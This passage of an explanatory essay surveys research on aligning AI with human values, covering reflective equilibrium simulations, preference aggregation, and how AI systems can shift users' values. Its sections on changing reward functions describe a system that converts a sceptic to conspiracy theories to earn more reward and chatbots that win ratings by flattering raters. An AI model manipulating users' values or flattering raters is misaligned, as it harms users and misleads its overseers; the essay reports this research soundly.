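More reflection may also take people further from values they now recognise. Carlsmith points out that a being with full information would need a mind far larger than a human one, and imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, but can't explain their appeal to the present Carlsmith, who would prefer a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or he may have gone wrong.

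Yudkowsky proposes giving distant volitions less influence, especially when they call for positive action. This is sensible, but it limits how much agreement reflection can produce. People extrapolated only as far as they would readily follow will probably keep many of their present disagreements, while people extrapolated much further may agree on something that none of them would now accept. Carlsmith concludes that a person's hypothetical selves have no authority over her unless she chooses to give it.

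### Whether reflective equilibrium brings people together

Reflective equilibrium is a more definite procedure, so it is easier to ask whether people who follow it would agree. Kelly and McGrath raise the objection that rational people who follow it perfectly may still end up far apart if their initial judgements differ, whereas a good method should lead them to the same views over time.

The philosopher Daniel Bonevac argued in 2004 that even one person's conclusions after reflection can depend on the steps she took to reach them. The woman in the trolley example, for instance, would have kept her verdict on the bystander if she had thought of the principle about redirecting threats first. This could easily happen to real people, since the order of cases affects even philosophers' verdicts.

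Simulations with the formal model of reflective equilibrium partly test both objections. They use 13,000 artificial topics, each with seven sentences and between five and eight random arguments connecting them. On each topic, two imaginary people start with different random commitments, which makes 26,000 starting points. When several options tie, the program follows each one, so one starting point can lead to several end points. The table counts full equilibria, in which a person has the highest possible score and her principles imply exactly the commitments she holds.

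| What the simulations counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Starting points that led to at least one full equilibrium | 13,621 of 26,000 (52%) |
| Of those, starting points that led to only one | 10,440 (77%) |
| Pairs with one full equilibrium each that reached the same one | 648 of 2,444 (27%) |

Someone who can reach a full equilibrium usually has only one available, but two people usually reach different ones. The 27% rate of agreement is hard to judge. In a second set of simulations, a typical topic had 22 different full equilibria, so two people would reach the same one less than 5% of the time if each were equally likely. But some equilibria are reached from many more starting points than others, and some of the pairs started with similar views.

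Two people can also move closer without reaching the same position. Their views are compatible if they can be combined without contradiction. At the start, 7% of pairs had compatible views, while 31% of the pairs of full equilibria they reached were compatible. Part of this rise comes from each person removing her own contradictions on the way to equilibrium, rather than from greater agreement between people. Many of the random starting sets of commitments contradicted themselves, and such a set can't be compatible with any other. On a measure that compares views sentence by sentence, pairs became only slightly more similar.

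Reflection led about 17% of the pairs that began with compatible views to incompatible ones. This happened when only a clumsy theory could account for both people's commitments together. Each person preferred a neater theory of her own, and these two theories contradicted each other.

Some critics go further and claim that reflective equilibrium could justify anything. To test this, the second set of simulations covered only 30 topics but tried all 2,186 possible starting positions on each. On a typical topic, 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria among them. So the process rules out most positions, which is a good reply to the charge that there are as many conclusions as starting points.

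The reply is weaker for single judgements. On all 30 topics, every sentence was part of some full equilibrium and its negation was part of another. The method therefore rules out most combinations of views but no particular view. A single starting point led to both a sentence and its negation, for every sentence on the list, in only 8 of 30,879 cases, so the range of views comes from differences between people. A defender could reasonably say that people who discover such differences haven't finished reflecting, but the simulated people never learn what anyone else thinks, so the simulations can't show whether learning it would help.

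### How much random sentences resemble moral views

In these simulations, the sentences have no content, they are connected at random, and each pair starts with random commitments. Most real people already think that cruelty is wrong and that parents should look after their children, so they begin with more in common than the simulated pairs.

The simulated people have other advantages, though. They accept the same arguments and give the same weight to a theory's neatness, and much of the increase in agreement probably comes from their shared preference for theories with few principles and many implications. Two real people may disagree about whether neatness matters in ethics. Real people also have far more than seven sentences to think about. A detailed application of reflective equilibrium to a real case can involve over a hundred, which gives more than 10^47 possible positions and many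 more chances for people to reach different ones.

It isn't clear which of these differences matters more. The main results hold under some changes to the weights. But Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four versions of the model in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* and found that its behaviour depends heavily on details such as the number of sentences and the weights. They decline to draw general conclusions about how well the versions perform. We shouldn't expect 27% of real people, or any other share from the table, to agree after reflection.

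### Ten people with the same rule

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model, in which people consider cases one at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments. Each case is a list of yes-or-no answers about its features. A person's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how far another case can differ from it and still fall under the rule.

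Suppose two friends describe broken promises by four questions: whether the promise was to a friend, whether it was explicit, whether the other person relied on it, and whether it was easy to keep. Their central case of a wrongly broken promise is yes, yes, yes, no, and they condemn any broken promise that matches it on at least three answers. They now consider a broken promise to a stranger that was explicit and easy to keep, and that the stranger relied on. The answers are no, yes, yes, yes, so only two match the central case, but both friends feel sure that breaking the promise was wrong.

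One woman changes her central case to no, yes, yes, no, and the other changes hers to yes, yes, yes, yes. The changes are equally small, and under both rules it is now wrong to break the promise to the stranger. They then consider an explicit, easily kept promise to a friend who wasn't relying on it (yes, yes, no, yes). Breaking it is wrong under the second woman's rule, because three answers match her central case, but excusable under the first woman's, because only one does. The women now disagree, although they began with the same rule and the same intuition and neither made a mistake.

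People in the model can also change their tolerance, give up the intuition, or set the case aside for later. Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people, using cases with five features. When people started with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. When they started with the same rule, they still diverged, and they diverged more when they had intuitions about more of the cases, because each conflict between a rule and an intuition required another choice.

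The groups did well when their members also considered the cases in the same order, agreed about which features mattered most, and usually resolved conflicts in the same way. Even then, agreement wasn't guaranteed, because most of the simulated people occasionally departed from their usual strategy. Giving everyone's intuitions a common pattern, in which all the cases they accepted shared a key feature, helped only when they had intuitions about few cases.

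These results support Bonevac's point about routes, but the model probably exaggerates it. Once a simulated person has accepted or rejected a case, she never reconsiders it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter added this restriction to ensure that each person reaches an equilibrium, and they argue that real people won't converge more effectively than their idealised ones. But the restriction must also make it harder for two people who have diverged to agree again. Without it, the first friend could look at the promise that nobody relied on, decide that her rule was too lenient, and move her central case back.

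The people in the model don't talk to each other either. Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect that conversation would bring them closer to agreement, and compare this to judges following earlier decisions. They also mention teachers who tell students which answer to a thought experiment is the most widely accepted. Such agreement may be useful, but it can reflect who spoke first or had the most influence. Yudkowsky wants to extrapolate how people would develop together, so his AI would have to distinguish this sort of influence from the correction of errors.

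### Adding up what is left

If people still disagree after reflection, a machine that acts for all of them has to combine their views. The Moral Machine's voting model combines voters' views into a single summary, which can hide what they disagree about.

Suppose a platform must choose one policy for all its users at midnight. It can lock their phones (A), send a reminder (B) or do nothing (C). The users form three groups of equal size.

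| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be stopped | A: lock | B: reminder | C: nothing |
| Wants a gentle prompt | B: reminder | C: nothing | A: lock |
| Wants to be left alone, and finds reminders useless | C: nothing | A: lock | B: reminder |

Each group's ranking makes sense. But two of the three groups prefer the lock to the reminder, two prefer the reminder to doing nothing, and two prefer doing nothing to the lock. Whichever policy the platform chooses, two-thirds of its users would prefer a particular alternative. Every user is consistent, but the majority preferences form a pattern that we would call inconsistent in a single shopper.

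The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Gabriel cites them, along with later theorems by Kenneth Arrow and others, as an obstacle to aligning AI by adding up preferences. The theorems show that any rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent overall ranking violates at least one very mild condition of reasonableness.

A standard preference model doesn't report the problem. The Bradley–Terry model, which gave the kidney patients their scores, is also common in training AI systems on human ratings. If the system compares every pair of options equally often, the best-fitting scores satisfy this condition for each option a:

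sum over b of the predicted share choosing a over b = sum over b of the actual share choosing a over b.

In the example, each policy wins two-thirds of the votes against one rival and one-third against the other, which adds up to 1. Equal scores give the same total, because the model then predicts half the votes against each rival. So the model gives the lock, the reminder and doing nothing the same score, as it would if every user were indifferent. The votes in each pair actually divide two to one, but collecting more votes in the same proportions wouldn't change the prediction.

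Siththaranjan and co-authors proved more generally that when people differ in ways a system can't observe, and the system learns one set of scores from all their comparisons, it ranks the options as a Borda count would. A Borda count gives an option one point for each option below it on each person's ranking. An option's average points per person equal the sum of its vote shares against the other options, which is the right-hand side of the condition. The left-hand side rises with the option's score, so an option with more Borda points must have a higher score.

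This can hurt a minority, because the count doesn't measure how much an outcome matters to each person. Suppose a cooking assistant can give recipes with or without allergy warnings. Of a hundred users, ninety find the warnings slightly annoying and ten could become ill without them. With only two options, a Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so the recipe without warnings wins. If an unnecessary warning does 1 unit of harm and an illness does 100, including warnings does 90 units of harm in total, while leaving them out could do up to 1,000. In the model, the recipe without warnings leads by ln 9, or about 2.2, the same lead it would have if every user were alike and chose it nine times in ten.

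A Borda count can also help a minority for a bad reason. Suppose 55% of people prefer X to Y and 45% prefer Y to X, so X wins. Now add Z, a slightly worse version of Y that everyone ranks just below it. The majority's ranking is X, Y, Z, and the minority's is Y, Z, X. X gets 1.10 points per person, Y gets 1.45 and Z gets 0.45, so Y wins although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Whoever chooses the answers that people compare can therefore influence which group's preference wins.

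### Principles that different people could accept

Gabriel recommends looking instead for principles that people with different moralities could accept as fair. He argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, evidence and reason probably wouldn't persuade everybody else, and building the theory into powerful machines would impose it on people who reject it.

People may already agree on some principles, even if they support them for different reasons. Rawls called this an "overlapping consensus". One person may defend human rights because she thinks life is sacred, and another because he thinks they promote welfare. Gabriel considers human rights a promising basis for AI, but notes that rights against harm, which have wide support, give little guidance about what a machine should do. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

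People can also use the same words and still disagree. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they were converging on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But the documents differed over what the principles meant and how to apply them, and some regions, including Africa and Central Asia, had little representation.

Another test is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where they don't know their social position or their own moral beliefs. This works well for the cooking assistant. Someone who knew only that she had a one in ten chance of needing the allergy warnings would probably put up with the annoyance. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil would also want AI to be safe and under some human control, and might require it to benefit the world's worst-off people.

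But the veil of ignorance also idealises people, and not everyone will accept it. A believer who thinks that God's law should govern public life may see no reason to follow principles that she would choose only if she forgot her faith. Gabriel's remaining option is to let people discuss and vote on the principles, but he acknowledges that this can bring the cycles back. He doesn't expect a perfect method, and thinks that designing a good enough one is partly an art.

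Sometimes a fair principle removes the need for a common ranking. The three groups of phone users could all accept that each person should choose her own midnight setting. This doesn't work for a kidney that only one patient can have, or for the hospital that turns people away.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed short descriptions of how an AI system should behave from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was requested by 49% of them, and fewer than 25% asked for any other single value. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted to hear all sides, and a few wanted facts that others find offensive or unpopular.

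Someone who doesn't mention politeness may still want it, so the low percentages don't show that people disagree. 331 people asked for politeness and only four asked for the opposite, while nobody rejected truthfulness. People openly disagreed on only a few subjects. Among the 15% who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Among the 11% who mentioned restrictions on harmful content, 65% wanted them and 23% opposed them. These figures are approximate, because two people who independently classified a sample of the answers agreed only moderately. The respondents were also English-speaking crowdworkers giving brief answers, so the survey gives a starting point for reflection but can't show whether people would agree afterwards.

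Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that many people attached conditions to their requests, for example that an AI should never sound human unless asked to. A default that each user can change would satisfy many people on both sides of the dispute about whether AI should sound human. It would do less to resolve the dispute about harmful content, because some respondents wanted restrictions to stop other users from getting information they could use to hurt people.

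## Which judgements count when values change

A person's own values can also change over time. Elena is in her thirties, values long trips and late evenings with friends, and is deciding whether to have a child. If she has one, she will probably care far more about the child than about the trips. This would be a real change in her values, not noise in her answers, so anyone who wants to help her decide has to choose which of her values to go by.

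Suppose, with invented numbers, that Elena now rates a life without children at 6 and parenthood at 4. If she became a parent, she would rate parenthood at 9 and a life without children at 2. If she stayed childless, her values would not change.

### Earlier, present and later values

Elena should not have a child if she goes by her present values. This answer leaves the decision to the person who has to make it, but it ignores her later self, who will live with the result for decades. Her later values can't decide this either, because she will approve of whichever choice she makes. If she has a child, she will prefer parenthood by 9 to 2, and if she doesn't, she will still prefer her freedom by 6 to 4.

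Her earlier values seem to have the weakest claim. If she wanted four children at nineteen and has since lost interest, few people would think she owes it to her younger self to have them. But Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes a most prudent life as one spent coordinating and satisfying past desires as well as present and future ones.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of selves with different values. He argues that the person should take a weighted average of how those selves value each outcome. If Elena gives her present and future selves equal weight, having a child scores (4 + 9) ÷ 2 = 6.5 and staying childless scores 6. If she gives her present self 70% of the weight, having a child scores 5.5. Staying childless scores higher once her present self has more than 60% of the weight.

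The average makes the disagreement explicit, but Elena still has to choose the weights, and her past choices don't determine them. Averaging also assumes that the parent's 9 and the childless woman's 6 are on the same scale. If parenthood merely leads people to describe their feelings in stronger terms, the average will be biased towards parenthood.

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, doubts that Elena could fill in the 9. She argues that people don't choose rationally, whichever way they choose, if they decide by imagining what having a child would be like for them. Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, quotes her clarification that people can still decide rationally in some other way. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) that people can decide rationally whether to try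 for a child. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Elena could distrust her imagination and ask parents who once shared her doubts how they feel now. But even if she could forecast the 9 exactly, she still wouldn't know how much it should count.

Asking what Elena would endorse on reflection doesn't avoid the problem either, because the answer depends on whether the ideal Elena knows what it is like to be a parent. That knowledge may change people's values, much as the novel in Carlsmith's example turns its readers into egoists.

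### When the helper can cause the change

Besides forecasting, an adviser that Elena trusted could show her cheerful families every day until she wanted one. Her approval afterwards wouldn't prove that this was acceptable. Pettigrew discusses Paul and Sunstein's worry that a person may approve of a nudge (a small change in how someone encounters a choice) only because it changed her values.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, situations change but the reward function stays fixed. In their model, the person's reward function can also change, and the AI system's actions can change it.

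At each step in their main example, a system can show Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories, so he scores doing nothing at 10 and being shown one at −100. But one exposure makes him a believer, and he then scores further exposure at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the system stops showing him theories, he goes back to his original views.

Suppose the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them at each step. Over two steps, showing him theories earns −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him, although he starts out firmly against it. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change. If life after the change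 can score higher on average than any life without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

Carroll and colleagues adapt a second example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, the greatest ambition of a man called Derek is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant can push him into it, and once he is a poet he hates it. The table shows what a system would do to the man in each example under the eight notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare.

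| What the system goes by | Bob, initially a sceptic | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| His values at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| The values he ends up with | Converts him | Pushes him until the last step |
| The values he started with | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| The values he would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| His values at each moment, but without altering how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
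| His values now, ignoring the future | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| One set of values that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Every set of values he could come to have, none of which may judge the result worse than inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Judging by starting values protects Bob only because he starts as a sceptic. If he started as a believer, the system would keep feeding him theories and would pull him back if he began to doubt. Using Derek's starting values also fails him, because the best way to satisfy his ambition is to turn him into a man who regrets it. Using the values he would have developed by himself has the same fault, and a system that does this can't help anyone develop better ones. A system that ignores the future can't plan to change people's values, but it will serve clickbait, which pleases them immediately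 and makes them trust the system less later. Using the correct values will give good results, but designers must first know which values are correct.

Two of the rules keep the system from influencing either man. One forbids it to alter how a person's values develop. The other, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, requires that the result be no worse than inaction by any set of values the person could come to have. These rules can also stop a system from doing anything useful. Suppose Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired she hates being nudged, but once she is moving she wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob, so under either rule the trainer may not nudge her and she stays on the couch.

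A rule based only on these numbers also cannot recommend nudging Diana but not Bob, because the two cases are mathematically identical. Many of us would want that result, though Carroll and colleagues are unsure whether Diana should be nudged. The numbers leave out the facts that distinguish the cases, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true and whether Diana signed up for a trainer.

The examples are tiny and use invented numbers. But Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows every reward function a person might have and how each action would change it, so the difficulty would remain even if somebody fully solved the problem of inferring values from behaviour. It also matters in practice. They argue that some recommender systems in effect go by users' values at each moment, and that the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles going by the values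 people end up with. A chatbot trained this way can earn good ratings by flattering the raters.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They take it for granted that AI systems will influence what people want, and try to say which influence is acceptable. Their system would maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being over time, under five constraints:

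- It must not set her urges, goals and values against one another.
- She must not reject the outcome when she looks back on it.
- It may shift her preferences only so far and so fast, compared with a baseline such as what a human tutor would have done.
- It must not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

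The constraint on beliefs is the most useful addition because it can distinguish Bob from Diana. Conspiracy theories usually make people's beliefs less accurate, whereas exercise doesn't. The constraint on looking back can't distinguish them by itself, since a converted Bob approves of what happened to him. A limit on the size of the shift can't either if both of them change by the same amount.

Accuracy helps less with a religious conversion, because believers and unbelievers disagree about the facts. It may not help with Elena either, because she could become a parent without acquiring any false beliefs. Kanwal and Tran also don't specify how large each limit should be or which baseline to use, so their proposal is still a plan for a method. They admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

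### A whole society in the loop

The influence can also run both ways. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that learns from its users' beliefs while the users learn from it. Each user hears her own opinion back, mixed with everyone else's, and takes it for independent evidence. The group never settles on the truth if the number of users, multiplied by the weight the model gives each user's belief and by the weight each user gives the model's, is above 1. In simulations, the group became confident of something false. With 100 users, the product is 0.25 when both weights are 0.05, which is below the threshold, and 4 when both are 0.2.

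The theorem is about people estimating a number that has a right answer, so it applies to moral views only by analogy. It also holds the weights fixed, although people probably trust each voice less as a group grows. In real conversations, the researchers found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of users' messages after releases of new GPT versions, but in some cases diversity rose over time.

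If such a feedback loop did affect moral views, it would preserve their mistakes too. A system trained on the judgements of slaveholders in 1700 would have repeated them to the next generation. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore want AI systems to learn how moral views change as well as what they are today.

ProgressGym provides data, models and tests for studying how AI systems respond to changing human values. The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text, nearly all of it in English, dating from 1221 to 2022. They trained two versions of the language model Llama 3 on the text of each century, which gave them 18 models to stand in for people of the past. A questionnaire of 5,104 items places each model on 19 dimensions of value, such as how it chooses between conflicting moral rules. An AI system then works through the centuries in order and attempts three tasks.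 The first is to follow people's values as they change, and the second is to predict how they will change next. In the third, the system's own output influences the simulated people, and the test measures whether their values still move towards those of later centuries.

The simplest method retrains the system on each new century's preferences. The other methods extend the trend in those preferences. For example, if approval of a practice fell from 80% to 60% in one century, the system might train on 40% for the next. The table gives each method's best score on each task. Higher scores are better, and scores on different tasks aren't comparable.

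| Task | Retraining on each century | Simpler extrapolation | More complex extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 7.03 | 6.95 | 6.75 |
| Predict | 31.68 | 31.33 | 30.07 |
| Co-evolve | 38.65 | 36.54 | 38.96 |

So the method that makes no predictions scored best at predicting moral change. The gaps are small, and the ranking also depended on which of two standard training techniques the researchers used. They reasonably call the results exploratory, and they acknowledge that their historical models reflect the trends of their centuries only to a limited extent. One likely reason is that Llama 3's training data already included a great deal of modern text, so even the thirteenth-century model started with information about later events such as the abolition of slavery.

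Newer projects avoid that problem by training models from scratch on old text alone. Examples include *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which uses Polish writing from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question", a small version of the Polish model produced the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger version wrote a birth notice when given a neutral news opening. A faithful model of the period has to be able to reproduce its prejudices as well as its ordinary news, which is a good reason not to take moral advice from it.

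In an experiment with 240 people, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) found that talking to a model trained only on text from before 1930, rather than a modern one, made participants less inclined to believe that people used to be more moral. However, *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, warns that the written record is a biased sample of what people did, and that a model trained on old texts may not capture how their writers thought.

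### Whether a moral trend is evidence

ProgressGym's scoring is a deeper problem than its data. Two of its three tasks give systems credit for coming close to the values of later centuries. This treats whatever came later as progress, although ProgressGym describes its approach as neutral because it makes no assumption about which way morality should move. If values became crueller over the next century, a system would score well on these tasks by adopting the crueller values early.

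A trend supports a moral view only if people are more likely to move towards the view when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose right views spread 60% of the time and wrong ones 50%. If we start out thinking a view has an even chance of being right, seeing it spread should raise that chance to about 55%. If wrong views spread only 10% of the time, the chance should rise to about 86%. So to judge how strongly a trend supports a view, we need to know what makes moral views spread.

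Some causes of changes in values are encouraging. People defended slavery partly with false claims about the people they enslaved, and a moral view that depends on a factual error ought to lose support when people discover the error. On a smaller scale, Kanwal and Tran report that when they corrected students' mistaken folk theories, the students' educational preferences changed. Another encouraging cause is that people come to consider interests they used to ignore, so their verdicts leave less out. *Bounded Morality* (2026) describes moral growth, in individuals and societies, as taking more into account and reasoning about it more deeply, as knowledge and culture allow. But it measures progress against a moral objective fixed in advance, so it can't establish whether that objective is right.

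Views also spread because armies, churches and states impose them, and the people who lost may have left few documents. Power can shape what people want as well as what they write down. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that preferences about work, care and obedience come partly from unequal power rather than free choice.

We also judge the past by standards that the past produced. We call the changes that led to our own views progress, just as Elena would approve of parenthood once she was a parent, and people with a different history would probably say the same about theirs. Sometimes it isn't even clear that moral principles changed. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) discusses societies in chronic scarcity that abandoned or killed some of their members, and argues that these practices, abhorrent to most people now, were adaptive at the time.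 That doesn't make them right, but if people stopped once there was enough food, their principles may have stayed the same while their circumstances improved.

Believing in moral truths doesn't solve this problem. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that even if they exist, we would still need a way to infer them from data about behaviour, and philosophers who believe in them disagree about what they are.

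A trend by itself is therefore weak evidence, and how much it should count depends mostly on why it happened. The turn against slavery is good evidence because people gave up false beliefs about enslaved people and more of them listened to those who had been enslaved. A trend should also count for more when people who stand to lose by it come to accept it, since their interests and power worked against it.

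### What a record of choices leaves out

A record of choices includes none of these explanations. Edelman and colleagues point out that in a ranking of options, even society's rejection of slavery looks no different from a change in taste.

The same is true of individuals. Suppose two women take up the same religion. One reads and argues about it for a year, while the other joins a group that gradually cuts her off from friends who might object. Afterwards both pray, fast and donate in the same way, so records of their later choices could be identical.

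A longer record would help a little, because it could show when each woman changed, how quickly, and whether the change lasted once the people around her stopped encouraging it. If a platform randomly varied what its users saw, its records could even prove that it had caused a change. But a cause isn't necessarily a bad influence. Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that our values can change because of outside forces, something within us, or no particular trigger. The source alone doesn't show whether a change is bad, since a good teacher is an outside force and some obsessions start from within. Keswani and colleagues found that participants' choices between kidney patients drifted over two weeks. They ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or neither, and answer that it depends on whether the change was arbitrary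 or the person had adopted new values.

To find out, somebody has to ask the person for her reasons and then test them. If the convert says that a historical claim persuaded her, an interviewer could show her good evidence against it and see whether her confidence falls. If it doesn't fall when any of her reasons is challenged, they probably aren't what moved her. The interviewer could also tell her how the group recruits people and ask whether she still accepts what it did. These tests aren't decisive, because a skilful group supplies its members with fluent reasons and answers to objections, and sincere believers may keep a view after losing one argument for it.

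What people say beforehand is harder to contaminate. If Diana hired the trainer on a day when she was rested, and asked it to ignore her complaints, her request counts in favour of the nudge. Bob, by contrast, never asked to be converted. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent such wishes about being influenced. Adding them would clearly improve it but wouldn't settle every case. Elena can agree in advance to let parenthood change her, but if Paul is right, she can't know what she is agreeing to.
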